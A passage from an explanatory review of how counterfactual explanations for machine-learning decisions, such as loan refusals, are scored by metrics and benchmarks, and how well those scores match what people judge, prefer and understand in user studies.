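A varied set of counterfactuals is meant to include something that suits the person. In the loan example, counterfactuals A and B are 1.5 apart when each feature is divided by its median absolute deviation. A and another counterfactual with an income of $145,000 are 9.5 apart, so this pair looks far more diverse, although the second counterfactual is just an absurd version of A's route to the loan. Ahmed and colleagues therefore also report how far the set lies from the original input.

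The last common score is agreement with a second classifier $h$, trained on the same data:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\bigl[h(x'_i)=y'\bigr].$$

Brughmans and colleagues take it as a sign of plausibility if a counterfactual still works after the model changes. They argue that a counterfactual that lies among real data should survive such a change. Suppose a second bank uses the same formula but a threshold of 5.2. It would refuse counterfactual A, which scores 5.0, and approve an applicant with an income of $60,000. The $60,000 counterfactual is better by this measure. It is also safer advice, but the applicant learns less from it about the first bank's threshold.

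### How the distance decides the winner

Counterfactuals A ($5,000 more income) and B (one card fewer) are equally sparse, but which of them is closer depends on the scale:

| Distance | A | B | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, with income in $1,000s | 5 | 1 | B |
| Divided by median absolute deviation (10 for income, 1 for cards) | 0.5 | 1 | A |
| Divided by range (100 for income, 10 for cards) | 0.05 | 0.1 | A |
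| Divided by range, after a customer with 25 cards joins the bank | 0.05 | 0.04 | B |

The raw distance depends on the units, since recording income in tens of thousands would turn the 5 into 0.5. The range depends on the two most extreme customers, so one person with 25 cards can change which explanation counts as closest for everyone else. None of these scales reflects how hard a change is for this applicant.

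Brughmans and colleagues saw a similar reversal in a large comparison. They ran ten algorithms on 40 datasets with two kinds of classifier, for a sample of 160,000 explanations, and ranked the algorithms on every case from 1 (best) to 10. Two of the algorithms, Google's What-If Tool and the plainest version of NICE, are nearly the same. Both return the most similar existing case that the model puts in the other class, but NICE considers only cases the model classified correctly. To measure similarity, the What-If Tool divides numerical differences by the feature's standard deviation, and NICE divides them by its range. On neural networks, the What-If Tool had the better average rank when differences were scaled by standard deviation (4.96 against 5.37), and NICE did when they were scaled by range (5.10 against 5.34). Both results were statistically significant.

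The choice of distance did not change the overall ranking much, though. Ranks under four different distances correlated at above 0.9 with one another, and at 0.76 to 0.85 with ranks for sparsity. Some of this agreement probably comes from the ranking rule, because an algorithm that found no counterfactual received the worst rank under every distance, and five of the ten algorithms failed on at least a fifth of the cases. Even so, the choice of distance seems to matter little when methods differ greatly, but it does matter when they perform similarly, and for the applicant who will receive either A or B.

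Proximity and sparsity can still rank methods very differently. The Adult dataset holds American census records, which the model uses to predict who has a high income. *Recourse Bench* encodes the dataset in 51 columns, with a separate 0-or-1 column for each possible value of a category such as marital status. With a linear model, a method called CoGS changed 1.1 columns on average, at a distance of 0.437. Another, ClaPROAR, changed all 51, at a distance of 0.164. ClaPROAR ranks last on sparsity but well ahead of CoGS on proximity.

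ClaPROAR's average distance of 0.164 is suspiciously small. A complete change from single to married moves two columns by 1 each, a distance of about 1.41, so few of the counterfactuals can include a complete change of category. Most of them probably describe people who are slightly less single and slightly more married, much like the race values of 0.3 that Wachter and colleagues found. The benchmark also treats sex and age as unchangeable, yet a count of 51 changed columns out of 51 seems to mean that those two changed as well.

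A method can also lower its average distance by failing to explain difficult cases, if the average leaves those cases out. Suppose the bank refuses a second applicant, with features (30, 5, 2) and a score of 3.0, who would need $20,000 more income. A method that explains both refusals has an average scaled distance of (0.5 + 2)/2 = 1.25, while one that finds no explanation for the second has an average of 0.5. The distances in *Recourse Bench* appear to be averages over successful cases only. For a neural network on COMPAS, Wachter and colleagues' method has the shortest average distance, 0.070, but it flipped only 74% of cases. Among methods that flipped all cases, the shortest is 0.191. Brughmans and colleagues avoid this problem by giving a method the worst rank when it finds no explanation.

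### Scoring a method by what it optimises

A method that searches for the smallest distance has an advantage when distance is also the score. If the bank's software minimises distance in units of median absolute deviation, it returns A at 0.5, and no other method can do better on that scale. This is useful evidence that the search works, since many searches fail to find the smallest distance. But it doesn't show that A is easier to understand or achieve than B, because the method and the score are based on the same assumption that a smaller distance is better.

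The same circularity penalises methods built on a different assumption. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that most benchmarks use a few standard distances because it is hard to define a meaningful distance for a particular problem. A method that defines a distance fitted to its own data is therefore bound to score poorly on these benchmarks.

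One version of NICE looks for counterfactuals that an autoencoder can rebuild well. Brughmans and colleagues are unusually open in acknowledging that measuring plausibility by reconstruction error favours this version, so they added four other measures. With random forests (classifiers that combine many decision trees), this version and plain NICE were almost level on reconstruction error, with average ranks of 2.88 and 2.91 (lower is better). On distance to the five nearest training examples, it ranked clearly worse, at 2.54 against 1.77 for plain NICE.

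But the replacement score is also biased, in this case towards plain NICE, which returns real training examples. The nearest neighbour of a training example is itself, at a distance of zero, unless the software excludes it. Brughmans and colleagues call such a counterfactual plausible by definition. That may be a reasonable definition, but it means a good plausibility score mostly reflects the definition, not a finding about the method.

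The results for DiCE, a method designed to produce varied sets of counterfactuals, suggest that "plausibility" covers several different things. With random forests, DiCE ranked third of the ten methods on agreement with the second classifier and fourth on two scores related to reconstruction error, but eighth on reconstruction error itself and last on distance to the nearest neighbours. If all these scores measured one construct, its rank should not vary this much. Brughmans and colleagues found only a medium correlation among the scores and recommend using more than one. That is sensible, but averaging them would not show which, if any, tracks what a person finds believable.

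Dandl and colleagues avoid choosing weights for the different scores. Their software includes a method that returns each counterfactual it has found unless another is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The user can then see the trade-offs between scores and pick from the set. The set still depends on the distance and plausibility measures chosen for the search.

### What a survey of 100 methods found in 2021

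A 2021 survey of 100 counterfactual methods examined how much evidence linked these scores to people's responses to explanations. It identified five deficits, the first of which was the neglect of users. Of 117 papers, 36 reported a user study of any kind, and 25 (21%) tested a particular method on people. Only seven compared methods by testing them on people.

The second deficit concerns plausibility, broadly meaning what people find acceptable. Researchers defined plausibility to suit their method and then scored it by the same definition, so a method built to stay near the data counted as plausible because its output was near the data. But an output can be near the data and still make no sense, such as a house with 2.312 rooms, which is very close to a house with two. The survey found no user study confirming which distance measure matches people's sense of how close two cases are.

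The third deficit concerns sparsity. Few papers gave a number of changed features, and those numbers ranged from one or two to between 8 and 30. The fourth deficit is coverage, meaning how often a method produces a good explanation over a representative set of cases. Papers reported coverage for only 22% of the methods. The fifth deficit concerns comparative testing. Only 40 of the 100 method papers reported any, and some of those compared only variants of the same algorithm.

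An example from electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of electrical activity in the brain, shows how proximity can mislead. The survey shows two counterfactuals for one EEG trace. One is a real trace from the other class in the dataset, at a distance of 38.29, and the other is an artificial trace generated by Wachter and colleagues' method, at a distance of 3.88. The artificial trace is about ten times closer and changes less of the signal, but it contains a spike, and a program that detects unusual data classified it as out of distribution. Ranking by proximity or sparsity would still put it first. The survey predicts, but did not test, that users would find neither trace plausible. If so, even a counterfactual taken from real data can seem implausible to users.

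These figures describe the field in 2021, but the gap persisted. In 2022, Brughmans and colleagues repeated the complaint about missing user studies, and in 2026 Ahmed and colleagues described their own distances as "proxies for true actionability" that need evaluation with people.

### Running 27 methods again

Comparisons between methods also assume that the software reproduces each method's published results. CARLA, a Python library released in 2021, was an early attempt to run recourse methods on tabular data in one environment. According to Ahmed and colleagues, it has no systematic check that its versions of the methods still reproduce the original results. They built *Recourse Bench*, which includes such a check. For each of its 27 methods, they listed the main claims of the original paper, reran the method, and counted a number as reproduced if it was within 15% of the published one.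 They had the original code and data for 18 of the methods.

Their logs contain 55 claims. They marked six as verified, which belong to three methods (APAS, CFVAE and ProPlace), and 43 as partially verified. Of the six unverified claims, four were mathematical results that a computer experiment cannot test, and two needed experiments that Ahmed and colleagues had cut down or left out. They marked no claim as refuted. The individual numbers give a less comfortable picture. Fifteen methods had published figures to compare with, and added together, 517 of 725 comparisons passed. The methods varied widely:

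| Method | Figures within 15% | Where the others differed |
|---|---|---|
| CFVAE | 32 of 32 | |
| APAS | 57 of 58 | one sparsity figure |
| ROAR | 36 of 72 | mainly the cost of the changes |
| DiverseDist | 57 of 132 | distances and running times |
| CFRL | 3 of 7 | sparsity and closeness to the data |
| Growing Spheres | 1 of 4 | sparsity |

For ROAR, DiverseDist and CFRL, flip rates were generally close to the originals, but scores for distance, sparsity or plausibility differed. This is a problem because researchers use these scores to argue that an explanation is easy to follow or act on.

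A "partially verified" mark can also provide very little support for a claim. Growing Spheres received this mark for the claim that it finds sparse changes, although its sparsity figures did not match. The only figure that matched measures how well the classifier separates the two classes, which is unrelated to explanations. The claim that EMC-COLS improves "expected user satisfaction" received the same mark based on a comparison of 70 numbers, without any users. The claim that Wachter and colleagues' method balances loss and distance "for interpretability" also received it, based on a small artificial test in which the search crossed the threshold but no one interpreted the results.

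Ahmed and colleagues also checked the stability of their results. They normally drew up to 50 refused cases for each setting, and for COMPAS they repeated the draw with four random seeds. They report only minor variance, which is mostly true within those four runs, but some of the main results are very different. With the neural network, CFVAE flipped an average of 77% of cases in the four runs, with a standard deviation of about 3 points, but only 38% in the main results. With the linear model, DiCE's average distance was 1.245 in the four runs and 0.348 in the main results. A different draw is unlikely to explain gaps that large, so some other setting probably changed. This affects the conclusions, because Ahmed and colleagues cite the 38% as evidence that some methods cope badly with complex models.

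If a second laboratory runs the same method and gets a different distance between the original inputs and their counterfactuals, the score is not reliable, and a small lead over another method is weak evidence that the method is better. Matching results would not establish construct validity, though, because a flaw in the score itself would affect both laboratories' results.

### Data in which nobody seeks recourse

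Checking even a perfectly reproducible score against human behaviour requires a record of that behaviour, which the usual datasets lack. Bell, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity*, point out that all the well-cited work on recourse relies on synthetic data or on popular datasets collected for other purposes, such as Adult, German Credit (bank customers labelled as good or bad risks) and COMPAS. None of these datasets records a refused person who received advice, acted on it and applied again, so they cannot show whether people find a change at a distance of 0.5 easier than one at a distance of 1, or whether people attempt either.

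The datasets fit the idea of recourse poorly in other ways. No institution refuses anyone in Adult, so "recourse" there means becoming someone the model predicts will have a high income. For COMPAS, *Recourse Bench* fixes age group, race and sex but lets criminal history change, although a defendant cannot undo a past offence. It also uses Boston Housing, which describes housing rather than people, and treats every feature except the target as actionable. These choices are harmless when testing whether software runs, but they make it hard to interpret a low distance as a low burden on a person.

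Bell and colleagues knew of no public dataset of real recourse, and wrote that even the standard example of a bank giving recourse advice does not seem to exist outside the literature. The closest practice they found was the use of reason codes in American credit decisions. Code 24, for example, means that an applicant has too many bank cards with a high balance compared to the credit limit, but does not specify how many is too many or how far the balance would have to fall. Their own experiments used simulated applicants.

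To test whether proximity measures effort, a researcher would need to follow refused applicants over time and record the advice each received, what they tried to change, how much effort that took and what the bank decided next. Without such records, researchers can only compare computed scores with each other.

### What the scores are good for

Computed scores still have advantages. Researchers could not show 160,000 explanations to volunteers, or repeat a user study each time a programmer changes a setting. A computer applies the same test to every method, and anyone with the code can check the result. Despite its criticisms, the 2021 survey calls distance a rough but reasonable proxy for a method's overall performance and recommends keeping it in standard benchmarks.

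The scores are most convincing when they reveal a gross failure. On COMPAS, a method called LARR changed the prediction in every case with the linear model and in none with the neural network. DiCE needed more than four minutes for a batch of at most 50 cases, too slow for a website that gives applicants immediate decisions. Brughmans and colleagues give the example of a counterfactual that requires a loan applicant to wait until he is 140 years old, which any sensible plausibility score would catch. Judging such failures requires almost no theory about readers, because an explanation that is false, missing or impossible to act on will not help anyone.

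A small difference between two methods that both pass these checks is much weaker evidence. Reducing the average number of changed features from 1.2 to 1.1 would count as progress in a results table, but researchers would have to show that readers notice the difference. Averages can also hide the failures that these scores are well suited to detecting. A method that changes one feature for half the applicants and nine for the rest averages five, although no applicant receives an explanation with five changes. The survey therefore recommends reporting how many counterfactuals change one feature, two features, and so on up to five.

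## Whether the scores match people's judgments

*CEL*, the 2026 benchmark, states that checking flip rate, proximity, sparsity and plausibility together ensures "high-quality, actionable, and realistic explanations". Researchers can test that claim by scoring a set of counterfactuals, asking people to judge the same set, and comparing the results.

### Seven scores against 167 people

Liedeker, Ell and colleagues tested whether metric scores match people's judgments in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*. They trained a classifier on each of three public datasets, which covered poisonous mushrooms, obesity levels and heart disease. They generated all the counterfactuals with one method, which steers its search towards typical examples of the target class. It found a counterfactual for just under half of the test cases. From these they picked 85: 30 for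 mushrooms, 30 for obesity and all 25 available for heart disease.

The researchers recruited 167 people online and paid each £2.75 for a task that took about 15 minutes. Each participant saw 12 explanations, shown as tables with the changed features highlighted, and each explanation received about 24 sets of ratings. Participants answered five questions about whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. They answered on a scale from 1 ("Definitely Yes") to 4 ("Definitely No"), and the researchers averaged the five answers into a combined rating.

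Four of the seven computed scores were sparsity, proximity, distance to the nearest training examples and agreement with a second classifier. A fifth, the "trust score", compares the counterfactual's distance to training examples of its new class with its distance to those of the nearest other class. "Completeness" measures the extent to which the changed features include those that most influenced the model's prediction. "Diversity" measures how unrelated the changed features within a single counterfactual are to one another.

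| Dataset | Explanations | Scores with the clearest correlations with ratings | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 30 | Sparsity, proximity, distance to training examples, diversity | −0.38 to −0.64 |
| Obesity | 30 | Diversity, trust score, completeness | 0.37 to 0.52 |
| Heart disease | 25 | None | |
| All three | 85 | Trust score | 0.31 |

Over all 85 explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with the combined rating, and its correlation of 0.31 accounts for about 9% of the variation. The correlations for the other six scores were within 0.1 of zero. However, the mushroom and obesity datasets show opposite patterns, which partly cancel when the data are pooled. Seven scores, six ratings and three datasets give 126 correlations, so about six would look significant by chance even if the scores and ratings were unrelated. The strongest mushroom correlation, −0.64,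 is too large to dismiss as chance.

That correlation is harder to interpret. Liedeker and colleagues read the mushroom results as a preference for fewer and smaller changes. On the printed scale, though, a satisfied participant enters a low number. If the researchers correlated the raw numbers, a negative correlation with the number of changed features would mean that people were more satisfied when more features changed. Their interpretation holds only if they reversed the ratings first, and they do not report doing so. The average ratings they report seem to be raw numbers. Understandability has the lowest average, 1.87, which makes it the best-rated quality on the printed scale. If these averages used reversed ratings, it would be the worst-rated, and it would be odd for people to find a short table less understandable than satisfying.

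The direction of every correlation in the paper is therefore uncertain, including that of the trust score. The coding doesn't affect the sizes of the correlations, or the fact that diversity correlates with the ratings in opposite directions for mushrooms and obesity. Liedeker and colleagues suggest that the number of classes may matter, because the obesity model has seven classes and the other two models have two each. Another possible explanation is that people can change their eating habits but not the smell of a mushroom, so a mushroom counterfactual is a comparison with a different mushroom. Three datasets are too few to tell these explanations apart.

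### Combining the scores

Perhaps no single score predicts ratings but several together do. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 possible combinations of the seven scores, with five kinds of prediction model. They judged each by its success on explanations it had not seen, using

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2},$$

where $y_i$ is the actual rating, $\hat y_i$ the predicted one and $\bar y$ the average. A perfect model gets 1, and a model that always guesses the average gets 0. Linear regression averaged −1.25, which is much worse than guessing. Random forests did best, but still averaged −0.47. The highest value the researchers highlight is 0.33, for satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, from a random forest that used three scores. Since it is the best of 127 attempts on 25 explanations, some of it is probably luck.

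These failures are weaker evidence against the scores than they appear, because each model learned from only 20 to 24 explanations at a time. A linear regression on all seven scores has to estimate eight numbers. With so little data, it will fit noise and predict badly even if the scores carry some information. Overfitting would also explain why performance fell once the researchers added more than three or four scores.

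They report that 25 or 30 explanations per dataset gave them an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 or more, or a combination of seven scores with an $R^2$ of at least 0.40. Detecting an $R^2$ of 0.15 would have taken about 89 explanations per dataset. They argue that their sample is large enough, since a good proxy would produce a large effect and a correlation below 0.3 has little practical use. That seems fair for anyone who wants to replace user studies with a formula, but a score with a correlation between 0.3 and 0.5 could still be a modest but useful guide. A study of 30 explanations would miss a true correlation of 0.3 about two times in three.

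### Five questions with one answer

The ratings also have a problem, which is that answers to the five questions tend to move together. Liedeker and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.88. Alpha measures how closely the answers move together, and with five questions this value implies an average correlation of about 0.6 between pairs of questions. They also ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of answers that captures the most variation, and a single combination captured 74.1% of it.

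A high alpha is normally desirable because it suggests that the questions measure the same thing, but these five questions were supposed to measure different things. One asked about the accuracy of the model's prediction rather than about the explanation, and most people cannot judge from a table whether a mushroom is poisonous. The simplest account is that participants formed a general impression and answered all five questions from it. If so, averaging the answers, as Liedeker and colleagues did, is reasonable, but the average measures general approval. A correlation with the "understandability" column would be weak evidence about understandability in particular.

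For *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2024) wrote 30 counterfactual scenarios based on the output of real algorithms and had 206 people rate each on overall satisfaction and seven specific qualities. They deliberately varied the scenarios, so that some recommended a modest pay rise and others a change of age or a lower level of education. Nearly all the ratings correlated with one another, and the researchers think people probably grade an explanation as a whole.

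In a second paper on the same data, *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) asked which qualities predict satisfaction. They dropped ten careless participants and fitted a regression to the remaining 5,880 sets of ratings. With the other ratings held constant, an extra point for either feasibility or trust was associated with 0.36 more points of satisfaction. An extra point for completeness was associated with 0.17 more, and one for fairness with almost no change. Together the seven ratings explained about 76% of the variation in satisfaction, and a linear model explained about 72% in scenarios not used to fit it.

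That is far better than the computed scores managed, but the task was much easier, because the researchers predicted people's ratings from the same people's other ratings. The wording also matters:

| Label | Statement that participants rated |
|---|---|
| Overall satisfaction | "This scenario effectively explains how to reach a different outcome" |
| Trust | "I believe that the suggested changes would bring about the desired outcome" |
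| Understandability | "I feel like I understood the phrasing of the explanation well" |

The first two are close to paraphrases, so we would expect one to predict the other. The third concerns the English of the sentence. Domnich and colleagues included it mainly to screen out people who could not follow the language, and it does not measure whether someone understands a model. When they removed feasibility and trust from the regression, the other five ratings still explained 58% of the variation. They conclude that the remaining qualities matter too, but the result would be the same if people's general impressions influenced all their answers.

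Some of the overlap may come from the scenarios. Advice to change one's place of birth is infeasible, unfair and unconvincing, so a careful rater would give it a low score on every question. Separating these qualities requires advice that has some of them but not others. For example, the invented bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved her if she had taken her husband's surname. Changing her surname would be easy and, if the model really works that way, would get her approved, but the advice is plainly unfair. If people rated it as infeasible, their ratings would reflect a general dislike of the advice.

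### Distance and willingness to act

Asking about one specific judgment at a time avoids part of this problem. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, recruited 362 people in Japan who had jobs and no loans and were interested in borrowing for a car. Each imagined applying for a two-year loan worth a third of their annual income and filled in a profile of 16 features, such as education, position at work and hours of teleworking. Two weeks later, each received a refusal and five plans for getting approved.

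The plans came from a pool of 4,057 real profiles. For each participant, the researchers chose one of the profiles with the fewest differences, one of the nearest, and three at random, so the plans covered a wide range of distances. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether each plan was a reasonable explanation for the refusal and whether they would carry it out. Removing plans that required a change the participant called impossible left 1,738 evaluations. The researchers fitted nonlinear curves to these, allowing for differences between participants.

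The researchers measured distance both by counting the changed features and by adding up the sizes of the changes. Neither measure had a detectable relation to whether people found a plan a reasonable explanation. Some participants distrusted very small changes. One, told that a university degree in place of junior college would have been enough, wrote "That's it?" Distance did affect willingness to act, which was highest for the smallest changes, fell as the changes grew, and then levelled off. Distance can therefore help distinguish an easy plan from a moderately hard one, but not a hard plan from a very hard one, perhaps because people wouldn't attempt either of the harder two.

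The result on reasonable explanations has a serious weakness. The imaginary lender refused every loan above a quarter of the applicant's income, so it refused everybody, and the researchers left income out of the profile because every plan would otherwise have recommended raising it. As a result, no plan gave the actual reason for the refusal. A promotion might have raised the applicant's income, but two more hours of teleworking would not. Participants who rejected the teleworking explanation were therefore right, and the flat curve is weak evidence about how people judge true counterfactuals. This problem affects the result on willingness less, because people can say whether they would do something without knowing whether it would work. However, participants were only stating what they would do to get an imaginary loan, and they received 100 yen, less than a dollar, for taking part.

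### Letting each person set the weights

Tominaga and colleagues also found that much depended on the individual, and recommended distances that adapt to the person. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) tried to build such a distance in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*. In an initial pilot, 20 online workers considered 20 imaginary loan refusals and chose between two ways to get approved. They chose the option with the lower plain proximity 63.81% of the time.

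Choudhury and colleagues treat that figure as evidence against proximity, but the way they picked the pairs makes it hard to interpret. In every pair, plain proximity favoured one option and a weighted version, based on the researchers' guesses about which features are hard to change, favoured the other. They left out the pairs on which the two measures agreed, which may well have been easier to predict. Because choosing one option meant rejecting the other, the weighted version matched people's choices only about 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. The pilot is therefore stronger evidence that the researchers' guesses were poor than that proximity fails to match people's judgments.

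The participants' comments suggested why. One ranked education as the hardest thing to change, while another put it in the middle and credit score last. So the researchers ran a second study that estimated weights for each person. They interviewed 41 people by video, mostly students at an American university and their contacts, in two sessions of about an hour. In the first session each person made 25 choices between pairs of plans. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each feature $i$ a strength $\beta_i$ such that the probability of preferring a change in feature $i$ to one in feature $j$ is

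$$P(i \text{ over } j)=\frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i}+e^{\beta_j}}.$$

A feature that someone would rather not touch gets a low strength and therefore a high weight in that person's distance.

Weights can change which counterfactual is closer, as the loan example shows. On the range scale, counterfactual A ($5,000 more income) had a distance of 0.05 and counterfactual B (one card fewer) had a distance of 0.1, so A was closer. If the applicant gives income a weight of 3 and cards a weight of 1, A's distance rises to 0.15 and B's stays at 0.1, so B is closer for her.

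In the second session, each person saw 15 new refusals, each with two options, one better by plain proximity and the other by that person's own weights. People chose the personally weighted option 80.2% of the time, and only two of the 41 chose it in fewer than half of the cases. This is the strongest result in the paper, because the weights came from the earlier session. But the test used only cases where the two measures disagree, so it doesn't show how often personal weights would predict a choice between any two options.

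The interviewers also looked for limits by gradually enlarging a favoured change until the person switched to the other option or refused both. One person would not consider any credit score above 780, because it would take years of on-time payments, and another thought an income rise of more than 20% was unrealistic without a new job. A plain distance measure counts the step from 770 to 790 the same as any other 20-point step. Choices split almost evenly between round numbers such as $5,500 and exact ones such as $5,257.29, which did not support the idea that people would prefer round numbers.

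Choudhury and colleagues combined the weights and limits into a model of choice. It discards any plan that exceeds one of the person's limits, then picks the nearest remaining plan according to that person's weights. The model correctly predicted the person's choice in 27 of 32 scenarios (84%). The other 337 of the 369 scenarios were excluded because at most one option was acceptable. With so few cases, the true accuracy could plausibly be between about 68% and 93%. The researchers also acknowledge that they built and tested the model on the same data.

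### What a count or a distance leaves out

The evidence on sparsity depends on whether people are judging a plan or an explanation. In the car-loan study, people were most willing to act on plans with a single change, and in the pilot for personal weights, participants chose the sparser option in about 69% of cases. Short plans are less work, but short counterfactuals can seem too simple as explanations. On a scale from −2 (too simple) to 2 (too complex), the 30 scenarios of Domnich and colleagues averaged −0.26, slightly on the simple side. Their later paper cites work by Zemla and colleagues in which people preferred explanations of everyday events that combined several causes over those that gave only one.

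That later paper also calls complexity largely independent of the other ratings, and takes this as a sign that extra detail need not reduce satisfaction. But the complexity scale runs from −2 to 2, with the ideal at 0. Satisfied participants gave ratings near 0, and dissatisfied ones more often chose the extremes. A linear analysis treats −2 and 2 as opposites, so it can miss this relationship entirely. Sparsity might have the same problem, since a correlation near zero would not rule out that people dislike both one change and ten.

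Other studies found that the content of the changes matters. In *Evaluating Explainable Artifical Intelligence*, Förster, Klier and colleagues (2020) had 164 people evaluate explanations from several methods and found that concreteness, coherence and relevance were decisive, none of which is a count of features. In *Capturing Users' Reality*, Förster, Hühn and colleagues (2021) developed a method for producing coherent counterfactuals and asked 46 participants whether an example about house prices looked real or computed. That question tests plausibility, in the sense of what people find believable, more directly than distance to the training data does.

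*Evaluating the Practicality of Counterfactual Explanations* (Spreitzer, Haned and van der Linden, 2022) compared two methods instead of correlating scores with people's judgments. CARE searches for counterfactuals that are close to real data, keep related features consistent and respect limits on what can change. The version of Wachter and colleagues' method used in the study looked only for the smallest change that would flip the model's prediction. Of 135 participants, 113 preferred CARE, and they also rated its suggestions as more realistic, more sensible and less surprising.

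The study's design favoured CARE, because everyone saw its explanations first and it offered five suggestions while the other method offered one. When the researchers analysed the two datasets separately, CARE's advantage held for predictions about whether a student would pass a course. For predictions about whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, the only significant differences were in the number and variety of suggestions, which partly result from showing five suggestions instead of one.

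They explain the difference by noting that Wachter and colleagues' method often changed only the person's age. It recommended that the students be younger, which is impossible, and that the earners be older, which only requires waiting. A change of three years gets the same proximity score in either direction, but people judging the advice could hardly ignore the direction.

### Poor scores or poor ratings

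Weak correlations between scores and ratings could mean that the scores are poor proxies for what people value, or that the ratings are a poor standard for judging the scores. People paid a few pounds to judge cases of heart disease in strangers have little reason to look closely, and Liedeker and colleagues report that individual raters agreed little with one another. Averaging over 24 people improved the reliability of the ratings, but it was still modest.

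Unreliable ratings weaken any correlation. If $\rho$ is the reliability of the ratings and the computed score has no random error, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho}.$$

With a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.35, just short of significance for 30 explanations. Correlations also shrink when the explanations vary little. The combined ratings in that study averaged 2.10 on a scale from 1 to 4, with a standard deviation of only 0.22 across explanations. All the counterfactuals came from one method and had already changed the model's prediction, so there may have been few really good or bad ones. When Domnich and colleagues included deliberately bad scenarios, average satisfaction ranged from 1.4 to 5.2 on a six-point scale. A more varied set of explanations would be a fairer test of the usual scores.

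Ratings can distinguish between kinds of explanation. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) found that people who read counterfactuals reported clearly more satisfaction than people who read causal explanations, although satisfaction is separate from how well either group understood the system.

For recourse, the first reading has more support. In the two-session study, people's earlier choices predicted their later ones well, so their preferences were stable enough to measure, and plain proximity missed much of what they cared about. An unweighted distance also cannot, in principle, capture how hard a change is for a particular person, what limits they face, or the direction of the change. This evidence concerns what people say they would do, and a bank's real applicants might choose differently.

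The second reading is hard to dismiss for explanations, because people who rate an explanation usually cannot tell whether it is true. In the car-loan study, one participant rated a plan with ten changes, including a rise from employee to company president, 7 out of 7 as a reasonable explanation for the refusal, although the lender had refused because the loan was too large for the participant's income. A computed score that predicted such ratings perfectly would therefore be high for false explanations that people find reasonable.

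## Measuring whether people understand the model

Many researchers test what readers have learned about the model as well as collecting ratings. Readers can do well on each of the usual tests without understanding the model at all.

### Five measures and their shortcuts

In the most direct test, people predict the model's output for new cases. How well they do this after seeing explanations is the model's simulatability. For $M$ new applicants, with $\hat y_j$ a person's prediction for applicant $j$, the score is

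$$S=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\hat y_j=f(x_j)\bigr].$$

Suppose the invented bank refuses 16 of the 20 applicants in such a test. Someone who answers "refuse" every time scores 80%, so the raw score needs a baseline. If $S$ is a person's score and $b$ is the best score possible by giving the same answer every time, then $(S-b)/(1-b)$ is the fraction of the possible improvement over $b$ that the person achieved. For a person who scores 85% on this test, that fraction is only a quarter.

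People can also answer some test items by common sense, such as guessing without any explanation that the bank refuses a man with $20,000, a new job and six cards. A better item is the man with $50,000, five years and four cards, because the tempting rule "at least $50,000" gives the wrong answer for him. The items also have to be new, because an applicant who has read counterfactual A can answer a question about (50, 5, 2) from memory.

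Researchers can also ask people to predict the effect of a change, such as whether the bank would decide differently if the applicant had one card fewer. Anyone who has read counterfactual B already knows the answer to that question. And if most of the changes in a test flip the decision, someone who always answers "yes" will score well. However, *Features of Explainability* cites work by Lage and colleagues in which people took longer and made more errors when they judged whether a recommendation would change than when they predicted the recommendation itself.

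In a third kind of test, people choose an input that reaches a goal, such as an approval. In the bank example, they can pass by entering an income of $1 million, without knowing how the model uses cards or years in the job. They can also pass by copying the counterfactual.

A fourth approach is to have people describe the rule or tick the features that matter, but they can do this by repeating what the explanation mentioned. Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, studied a simulated app that advises people with diabetes on insulin. According to *Features of Explainability*, rules that contrasted the app's advice with an alternative helped participants identify the decisive feature and made them feel they understood the app better. They also tended to follow the app's advice even when it was wrong. Yet they predicted its advice no better than people without explanations,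 so identifying the decisive feature in a case doesn't show that someone knows how the app uses it.

The last measure is self-report, which remains common and requires participants only to give an opinion. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, had 166 people compare explanations of a system that detects fake reviews, and measured "understandability" by participants' ratings. A person could rate such an explanation as highly understandable without being able to predict which reviews the system would flag.

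Researchers have not agreed on which of these measures counts as understanding. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, examined 82 user studies covering all kinds of explanations. They note that most evaluations focus on understanding, trust and performance, but that researchers define and measure such qualities in several competing ways. They also discarded 18 papers because the participants lacked the knowledge for the task, such as people without medical training who assessed breast cancer predictions.

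An explanation can improve people's understanding of a model on one measure and worsen it on another. *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which explanations of how much each feature counts helped people predict the model's behaviour but made them worse at noticing its mistakes. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs to be able to notice mistakes at least as much as to predict the model's behaviour.

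### What a counterfactual adds to naming a feature

Warren and colleagues measured prediction and ratings in the same experiment. Their 127 participants tried out SafeLimit, an imaginary app that estimates whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. It uses the person's number of drinks, drinking time, body weight, gender, and whether their stomach is full or empty.

In a training phase, participants went through 40 cases. For each, they answered "over", "under" or "don't know", then saw the correct answer with a sentence of text. In a testing phase, they judged 40 new cases without feedback or text. Half the participants trained on the cases that the other half were tested on, which guards against one set being easier. The three groups differed only in the text:

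| Group | Text about John, who had 4 drinks | Correct answers, both phases | Satisfaction (8 to 40) | Trust (8 to 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
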